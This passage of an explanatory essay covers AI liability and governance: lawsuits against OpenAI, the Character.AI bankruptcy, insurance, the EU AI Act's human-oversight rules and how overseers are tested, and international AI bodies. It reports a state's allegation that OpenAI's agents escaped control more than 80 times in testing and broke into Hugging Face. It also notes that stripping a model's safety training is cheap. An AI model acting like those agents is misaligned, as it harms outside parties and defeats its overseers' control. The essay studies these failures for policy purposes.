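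California's suit, filed on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face, concerns OpenAI's conduct before it sells anything. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares, such as the use of a road. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta said, "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple," which is a simpler version of Easterbrook's argument.

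Public nuisance may be less simple. Oklahoma used it against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers and won $465 million, but the state's supreme court threw out the award in 2021, ruling that the doctrine did not cover the sale of a lawful product. California's case is somewhat different because it objects to dangerous tests, not sales. The penalties are also hard to predict. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, the maximum would be $200,000. If the judge counted each of a million misled customers, it would be $2.5 billion.

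Court orders could matter more than any money the states win. Some of the eight states suing OpenAI want to restrict its development of self-improving models unless it can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If a judge agreed, a consumer protection suit would produce a rule restricting frontier research before it causes harm. A court with no specialist staff would write that rule, and it would bind only OpenAI.

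OpenAI says California is singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes such misbehaviour seriously and wants practical safety standards for the whole industry. In reply to the eight states, OpenAI pointed to parental controls, reminders to take breaks and protections suited to a user's age. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. The Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the states' allegations may concern earlier events. The states doubt that the current version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

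Sharing a failing with the rest of the industry is not a complete defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for losing their barges in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast. Few tugs had them, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. OpenAI has a better argument about the remedy, because an order against it would leave Anthropic, Google and xAI free to keep testing as before. Meta had the same complaint in August, when it agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims from nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media and promised new safety measures. It then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

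The California case also suggests that evidence can be hard to get even with a state's powers. The California Attorney General's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with a little public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations, but if they are true, a grieving parent with a private lawyer would have little chance of learning more. A standing duty to keep logs and report incidents, like those in some new state laws on frontier models, would give investigators a record to start from, so they would not first have to dispute whether the company must produce one.

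### Defendants abroad

A court's judgment has little effect if the loser has nothing within the court's reach. In September 2024 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Clearview AI 30.5 million euros. Clearview, an American company that sells face recognition based on photographs from the internet, has no office in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The province is in a stronger position than the Dutch regulator because OpenAI has Canadian customers and presumably wants to keep them.

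When a manufacturer is foreign, the EU's revised directive lets the injured person sue the importer, the manufacturer's representative in Europe or, if there is neither, the company that stored and shipped the product. In some circumstances, the injured person may be able to sue an online marketplace. This works well for physical products such as robots, but someone who downloads an open-weight model directly from a foreign developer's website may find that none of these intermediaries exists.

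### Damage larger than the defendant

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, nine months after it agreed to settle with Garcia. It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and Disney had made an opening offer of $20 million. In early December the company announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its platform at auction, about a quarter of the value the Miami jury put on the losses from a single car crash. The sale was subject to the court's approval.

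Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how little may be left for people with claims against a failed AI company. It is not evidence that lawsuits ruin AI companies, since the company blamed high development costs. An American bankruptcy normally suspends lawsuits against the company, and injured people are usually paid after secured lenders and the costs of the case. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company says that it wants to dispose of all or nearly all its assets, after which there may be no business left to sue. It was once worth far more. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026) reports that Google paid $2.7 billion to license its technology in 2024. Garcia could also sue Google, and the judge let those claims proceed, but victims of a start-up without a rich partner would not have that option.

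Limited assets also weaken the incentive to be careful, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer worth $50 million runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $5 billion in damage:

expected damage = 0.01 × $5 billion = $50 million

expected payment = 0.01 × $50 million = $500,000

If the developer considers only its own finances, it will not spend $1 million on a precaution that removes the risk, even though the precaution is worth $50 million.

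Compulsory insurance would correct this in principle. An insurer covering the full $5 billion would charge at least $50 million, but much less if the developer took the precaution. A developer that could afford neither the premium nor the precaution would have to stop, which is arguably the right result. Most countries require drivers to have insurance for a similar reason. Insurers have long inspected factories and boilers before agreeing to cover them, and they could similarly demand security tests from an AI laboratory.

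Insurance for frontier models is hard to price because nobody has figures comparable to car insurers' records of millions of past accidents, and because one flaw could cause claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Some insurers are withdrawing cover instead. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered them wording that excludes generative AI from general business cover.

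Nuclear power offers a way around the shortage of data. Since 1957 American law has required reactor owners to carry insurance, currently $500 million per site, and they must now also share any further losses up to a total of about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial interest in how careful the others are. A similar pool of the largest AI developers could cover the damage from a serious cyberattack, and each member would want to know about its rivals' mistakes. But the owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, several times the American limit, and needed government support to do it. No pool could compensate anyone for human extinction, which OpenAI's founders wrote about in 2023.

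Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes to make developers pay for some of that uninsurable risk in advance. When a system causes a modest injury that could easily have been a catastrophe, he would let the court add punitive damages to reflect that risk. The breach of Hugging Face is the sort of case he has in mind. However, the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the breach had cost Hugging Face $5 million, a court would have trouble awarding more than $45 million in punitive damages, however much worse the breach might have been.

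## Design principles and how they become binding

A design principle specifies a precaution in advance, whereas a court that awards damages usually leaves the developer to work out which precaution would have avoided the injury. But people use the term for broad values, engineering requirements and the rules a company writes for its own model, and these differ greatly in how much they require.

The OECD adopted its principles for AI in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. They are values, namely that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democracy, be transparent, robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it. A British white paper of March 2023 lists similar values: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and obtain redress. The government gave its list no legal force and asked existing regulators to apply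 it in their own fields, much as defenders of the toolkit argument would like. Few people object to these values, partly because they don't specify what an engineer should build.

Engineering requirements for AI systems include keeping a log of what the system did, letting a person override it, telling users that they are talking to a machine, and blocking sexual content for children. An inspector can look for the log or test the override.

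OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's own public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. This may well produce better answers, but it makes the Spec more like the OECD's list and harder for an outsider to check. A company can also change its own rules whenever it likes, as Google did in February 2025 when it dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons.

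### Human oversight, from a value to a fine

The principle that people should stay in control of AI has moved further towards binding law than most. In spring 2019, the OECD called for a "capacity for human determination", and an expert group advising the European Commission put human agency and oversight first among its seven requirements. Five years later, the idea became Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

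The Act bans a few practices outright, requires disclosure for others, and leaves most AI alone. Its main design requirements apply to high-risk systems, which are either safety components of products the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, or systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that puts such a system on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The provider must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

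An engineer still can't build from that. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from CEN, one of the private bodies that write European standards, explains that the Act works through the product-safety system the EU uses for other products. In this system, the legislature states an essential requirement and a standard supplies the detail. For example, EU law requires most machines to have an emergency stop, and the matching standard specifies a red control, on a yellow background where practicable, that takes priority over everything else the machine is doing. Manufacturers may meet the law in some other way, but those who follow the standard are presumed to comply. This presumption applies only to harmonised standards, which are those the Commission requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal.

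The standard for human oversight of AI is still a draft, and DIN, Germany's standards institute, took comments on it until 7 October. DIN's edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), divides oversight measures into reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening when an alarm sounds, and watching continuously. It also has sections on how quickly a person must react, overloaded overseers, and systems too fast for anyone to interrupt in real time.

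A provider has to assess whether a high-risk system meets the requirements before selling it. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, it does this without an outside examiner, though national authorities can check later. A provider that breaches Article 14 will face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower if the firm is small. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

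### How to test an overseer

It is easy to check that a stop button exists, but harder to check that human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) presents a choice between checklists and experiments. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseer has had training and a warning about automation bias. This takes little effort, but an overseer can pass on every point and still approve whatever the machine proposes. In an experiment, the auditor would have people supervise the system for a time and would count the errors they caught.

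Experiments to measure how often people catch a system's errors can take a lot of work. Suppose an auditor slips 50 wrong recommendations into the output of a hiring filter and recruiters catch 30. They caught 60 per cent, but with so few errors the true rate could easily be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent. Estimating it to within 5 points takes about 370 planted errors. If the auditor plants them at the filter's normal error rate, say one in 20 applications, the recruiters must read 7,400 applications. At two minutes each, testing one version of the software at one employer takes almost 250 hours.

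Planting errors more often would save time but make the recruiters seem better at catching them than they are, because people miss rare things more often. In a 2005 experiment, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport screeners search bags. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods and using an experiment when the checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any setup could count as compliant, since a company can always explain afterwards why its arrangement was the best possible.

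Article 14 is more precise about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although police and border authorities are exempt where the law considers the requirement disproportionate. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 20 per cent of false matches, and the two judge independently, both will accept only 4 per cent. But if the second reviewer knows what the first decided and accepts half of the first one's mistakes, both will accept 10 per cent. The draft standard rightly includes a section on keeping the reviewers independent.

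The provider of an AI system can't fully control automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes an uneven division of responsibility for it between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the system. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides whether a recruiter has two minutes or ten seconds for each application.

### The delay

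None of the high-risk rules applies yet. The Commission asked CEN and its sister body CENELEC in May 2023 to write standards by April 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The EU then amended the Act. The amending regulation, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to the regulation, late standards and slow preparations by national governments made compliance more burdensome than expected.

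| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, for example on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine; fines for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
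| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring, 16 months late |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year late |

The Act will cover less than these dates suggest. Its high-risk rules don't apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless the system's design later changes significantly. A hiring filter that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore run for years without meeting Article 14. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

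The postponement also affects lawsuits. Until the high-risk rules apply, patients and other claimants cannot use a breach of them to make a court presume that a product is defective under the revised Product Liability Directive.

By October 2026 one harmonised standard was ready, and it concerns the provider's management rather than the product. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Its scope includes who in the company is responsible for what, how the company handles changes to a system, and how it reports serious incidents. These are useful, but a well-organised company can still sell a system that nobody can supervise.

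Leaving so much to standards also gives power to whoever writes them. Euronews (2025) reported a campaign group's count showing that 54 of the joint AI committee's 143 members came from companies and 24 from consultancies, while 9 per cent came from civil society. Companies belong on the committee because they employ most of the people who know how to build these systems. But how often an overseer may miss a wrongful rejection is also a question about rights, on which engineers have no special authority. After a complaint from a non-governmental organisation, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. The decision, of 25 November, noted that the Commission reviews standards before approving them, and encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

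The product-safety method is also hard to apply to general-purpose models, because they have no single intended use to assess. The Act covers these models in a separate chapter, which sets extra duties for the most capable ones and presumes that a model belongs in that group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice, but European Parliament Research notes that following the code does not give them the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

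### California's law on companion chatbots

A legislature can also write the engineering requirement into the statute itself, without relying on a standards committee. California did this for companion chatbots, which hold continuing, human-like conversations for company, in a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. If a reasonable user might take the chatbot for a person, the operator must make clear that it is not one. The operator must also maintain and publish a procedure for keeping the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including referral to a crisis line. If the operator knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is a machine and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for that child.

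Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. A court can easily establish whether the required reminder appeared. It would be much harder to determine whether reminders help lonely teenagers, and the law does not require the operator to find out.

The duties to children also depend on the operator knowing that the user is a child, so a company that avoids asking may avoid the duties. To address this, California passed a second law in 2025. From January 2027, it will require operating systems to pass a user's age bracket to apps, and will treat an app developer who receives it as knowing the user's age. The bracket will be based on the birth date or age that the person setting up the device enters, so a child who sets up their own phone can still enter a false one.

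### Whether principles change behaviour by themselves

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018) reports the best-known experiment on codes of ethics in computing. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 105 professional developers and 63 students eleven short stories about ethical problems at work. Some participants were told to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society, and others never saw it. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. This casts doubt on the idea that publishing principles is enough, although the sample was too small to rule out a slight effect, and reading a code once during a survey is not like working for years under a manager who enforces it.

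In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they kept these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half, and 11 companies scored zero for protecting their models' weights. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so some may have had better security than their scores suggest. Outsiders could not tell, which is a weakness of voluntary commitments.

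A legal duty can fail too. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. The researchers could not say how many of the rest were breaking the law, because employers largely decide whether the rule covers their software.

Unlike employees, AI models can be trained on the rulebook by their developer, but they can still breach it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used more than 300,000 prompts that forced a choice between two values, such as honesty and kindness. On prompts where OpenAI's models disagreed sharply with one another, frequent breaches of the company's Model Spec were 5 to 13 times as common as on other prompts. The AI models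 acting as judges agreed only moderately on what counted as a breach. These results are for the models and Spec of 2025, but replacing specific guidance with broad values seems unlikely to make breaches easier to judge.

Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue in *Against AI Half Measures* that voluntary principles can be worse than useless. They say companies promise to avoid practices that were never part of their business and keep quiet about the doubtful ones that make money. Principles and ethics committees give an impression of progress, so legislators put off writing rules. Hartzog and his colleagues rank self-imposed codes below measures such as transparency and reducing bias, which they consider inadequate alone but worth building on. They prefer legal duties of loyalty and care, binding design rules, and bans on the most dangerous systems.

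Their claim about delay is plausible but hard to prove, since nobody knows what legislators would have done without the principles. Some principles have plainly led to law. Article 14 grew out of one, and the AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen give an older example in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 without binding force, and the treaties that turned it into law took effect 28 years later, in 1976, which would be a long delay for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

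A stronger reply is that courts and regulators can use voluntary principles before any legislature acts. In a negligence case, a published safety code is evidence of what a careful company would do, although a judge may decide that an industry's code is too lax, as Learned Hand did in the tugboat case. Texas's AI law gives a company a defence if it finds a violation through its own internal review and substantially follows the voluntary AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company's own promises can also bind it. The FTC has treated broken privacy promises as deception since its 1998 case against the web host GeoCities. Hartzog himself, writing with Daniel Solove in 2014, described this development as something close to a common law of privacy.

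That history supports both sides. Regulators did make promises enforceable, but the companies chose what to promise, and Hartzog is not persuaded that thirty years of such cases have protected people well. A regulator can hold OpenAI to a statement that it tests its models for dangerous abilities, but would struggle to show that a model's behavior had broken a promise to care.

### Models that other people alter

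Design rules depend on the product staying roughly as its maker designed it. A lathe keeps its stop button, but logs, age checks and human approval are usually built into the software around an AI model, not into its weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any of them.

Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts another system to a high-risk use, becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. For example, an employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants has to meet Article 14 and the other requirements for providers of high-risk systems. The original developer must hand over documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. But the amended text removes that duty to help if the developer has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Most chatbot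 developers could put that in their terms, which would leave the employer responsible for a system it can't inspect.

The rules for altering general-purpose models have a different gap. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that would mean running about 10,700 H100 chips for 90 days. Removing a model's safety training can cost less than 20 cents, so someone can usually do it without becoming a provider.

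Some design choices are harder to undo than others. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on data from which developers had removed text useful for making biological weapons. The models still lacked that knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text, far more than it takes to undo an ordinary refusal. A rule about training data would therefore bind an open-weight model more firmly than a rule about what it may answer. However, the models were small, and they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Removing dangerous text also can't help with a skill like hacking, which grows out of ordinary programming.

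The EU's new ban on sexual images instead makes developers responsible for alterations that are too easy. Since 2 December it has been illegal to market a system that foreseeably produces such images "without requiring significant technical modification", unless it has reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent this. A developer who publishes weights with a weak filter may therefore be liable for what strangers do after removing it, if a court decides that 20 cents' worth of training is not a significant modification.

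## The international bodies and agreements that now exist

The EU can set design rules for foreign developers because 27 states have agreed by treaty to let shared institutions make and enforce law. No wider group of states has given shared institutions nearly as much power over AI. But governments have created several bodies since 2024 and signed many declarations.

| Function | Body or agreement | Who takes part | Legal force |
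|---|---|---|---|
| Study | UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | None |
| Study and testing | Network of national AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | None |
| Talk | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | None |
| Talk | US–China dialogue on AI | Two governments | None |
| Talk, training and technical standards | World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 signatories | A treaty, which China has ratified |
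| Setting rules | Council of Europe convention on AI | European and other states, and the EU | Binding on states that ratify it, once in force |
| Promises | Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | None |
| Promises | Bridgetown Call | Participants in a summit in Barbados | None |
| Company audits | White House accord | The US government and AI companies | Voluntary |

The table has no rows for international inspection or enforcement because none of these bodies does either.

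### The UN's panel and its dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, adopted resolution 79/325, which set the terms for a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on AI and report every year, but they may not tell governments what to do. At the conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments discuss the findings with companies, academics and campaigners. Neither body deals with military AI, and the panel has no right to demand a company's documents or visit its laboratories.

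The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate and that authoritarian governments could gain influence over AI through such bodies. Smaller states could therefore set up a panel without American agreement, but they could not have set up an inspectorate the same way, because an Assembly resolution cannot oblige the United States to let inspectors into OpenAI.

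The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026) that the panel released a preliminary report there, with evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. Guterres announced a child safety pledge, an AI fund, a training network and an environmental transparency initiative. Hickok and her colleagues belong to an advocacy group that had earlier proposed such a panel, and they see governments converging on an approach based on human rights. The American vote and the priorities of the new organisation in Shanghai suggest less agreement. The panel has at least worked quickly, as with its brief on the Hugging Face breach.

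### Testing with the developer's permission

A network of national AI safety institutes launched in November 2024, with Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU as founding members. For their first joint exercise, the institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that they could run without asking the company. Testing an unreleased model generally requires the developer's cooperation.

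In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the work fairly well. An inspectorate would need common methods of measurement before it could accuse anyone of breaking a limit, so the network is doing some of the technical work that inspection would require, but it has no more legal power than the UN panel.

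### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed at the end of July, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. By November there were 38 signatories, about a fifth of the UN's membership, not including the United States.

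Countries that sign a treaty of this kind usually have to ratify it before it binds them. China's legislature ratified the WAICO treaty on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported, and three days later the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to do so. According to Xinhua, the ministry's spokesman was still talking about preparing the organisation and getting it running. WAICO therefore has a treaty and a host city but is not yet operating.

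The international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) explains that the agreement creates only two organs, a decision-making Council and a Secretariat. The Council elects its chair at a yearly plenary, taking geographical balance into account. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source AI. WAICO will give priority to training and technical cooperation for developing countries, and will connect countries that need AI with those that can supply it. CCTV also gives an assurance that membership will not impose unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development, which would be hard to reconcile with compulsory inspections.

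Magliveras suggests that WAICO should take part in the UN's Dialogue as an organisation, and that its work should be a cornerstone of any legal instrument the UN panel might draft. WAICO's participation in the Dialogue would be easy to arrange, but the panel is unlikely to draft a treaty because its present terms bar it from prescribing policy.

A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed organisation with 14 other AI institutions and agreements. Four of the study's five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They scored how strongly each founding document emphasises various principles, from 0 to 1, and combined five of them:

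orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU's AI Act scored −2, the lowest possible, and WAICO scored +2. Among the bodies and agreements open to every state, only WAICO and a 2023 Chinese declaration scored above 1. Guey and colleagues conclude that China has found an unoccupied position with a general AI organisation that puts development first and does not ask applicants to share political values.

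The formula makes WAICO look more one-sided than it is. Because three principles count as positive and two as negative, an institution that fully embraced all five would score +1. WAICO scores one point above that, and the AI Act three points below. The scores also depend on how the researchers interpreted documents, and the researchers had not yet tested whether other readers would give the same scores.

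Their three predictions about WAICO have held up so far. They expected most members to be developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies, and most are. They expected no political test for membership, and governments as different as those of Brazil, Iran and Sudan have signed. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, whose members commit themselves to democratic values. Brazil and Serbia are exceptions, since they belong to the partnership and have signed the WAICO agreement. These were fairly safe predictions about a Chinese-led body, since the press had already reported the regional spread of the countries China had invited. Georgia fits the picture of two opposing camps less well, because it has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights.

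The study is out of date on WAICO's formal structure. Guey and colleagues gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, and in June WAICO had only one of the five. The founding agreement would bring it to at least four on paper. They thought WAICO would most likely become "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on positions to take to larger forums. The functions listed in the agreement are consistent with that, though technical standards could matter more than a caucus would. If dozens of countries adopted standards that suited Chinese models, they would find it cheaper to keep buying Chinese models.

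### A binding convention and three sets of promises

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe may join, and Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States have signed. The convention requires governments to keep their own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). They must also assess risks and give people whose rights AI violates a way to seek redress. Each government may either apply the convention's duties to private companies or take other appropriate measures.

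The convention's exceptions cover much of what people fear most from advanced AI. It leaves out national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so lawyers would first have to argue about whether the convention covered the break-in. The convention has no inspectors. Governments will report to a conference of the parties and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

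The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Dutch government's Treaty Database page, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026 but gives no date for entry into force. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

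Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A developer could therefore decide that outside testing is inappropriate without clearly breaking its promise.

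The White House accord is between the US government and American companies, but it covers more of the leading developers than the Paris Call does. President Trump and the companies signed it on 29 September as the Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for all AI. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) adds that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The accord comes closer to inspection than any of the international declarations, but it is voluntary and the auditors will work for the companies they examine.

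An AI safety summit in Barbados that ended on 23 November produced the Bridgetown Call to Action, which deals more with funding than with conduct. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean.

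### What the United States and China want

The American government objects to central control of AI as well as to particular institutions. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, rejected global governance in February, arguing that bureaucracy and centralised control would spoil the benefits of adopting AI. The United States also has more to lose from foreign inspectors than any other country, because its companies own most of the world's large AI computing clusters. Kratsios's argument is stronger against an agency with authority over ordinary uses of AI than against a narrow agreement, such as one on reporting dangerous incidents. The administration has been willing to discuss a narrow agreement of this kind with China.

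After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

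The incident channel may be the most useful product of these talks. If a runaway AI agent attacked a Chinese power company from an American server, Beijing would want to know quickly whether the American government was behind it, and Washington would want its denial to be believed. The two governments could use the channel without admitting inspectors, though each would have to trust what the other said.

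China presents itself as the defender of countries that the AI boom has left behind. Xi called WAICO an answer to the Global South at its launch, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China's 2025 action plan lists respect for sovereignty, an orientation towards development, safety and controllability among its principles. The emphasis on sovereignty lets governments accept Chinese help without foreign scrutiny of how they use AI, and it also protects China from such scrutiny. China supports global governance in the UN, but WAICO's promise of no unnecessary constraints suggests that China does not have an inspectorate in mind.

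### Smaller states and the one-year deadline

China is addressing a real need. In the study by Guey and colleagues, none of the eight Western and like-minded institutions made closing the gap between rich and poor countries a central aim, and six scored zero for it. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants there proposed that countries share regional pools of AI chips. At 2025 prices, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $31 million, which a group of small states might raise with help from donors. The 32,000 chips in the earlier example of a frontier training run would cost about $1 billion. A regional pool could therefore help local researchers adapt and test models, but it would not enable the Caribbean to compete with OpenAI.

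Smaller states also want a say in decisions about risk. A country with no AI company of its own can still lose its power grid to an AI-assisted attack, and it has no vote in Washington or Beijing. Mottley said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Security Council the next day that most states had had little say in technologies that would shape their futures, and that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carried the greatest responsibility. But taking part in international decisions gives a small state little leverage over a large one. For example, the model would remain in the United States even if Kenya disagreed with the US about a test result in the network of institutes.

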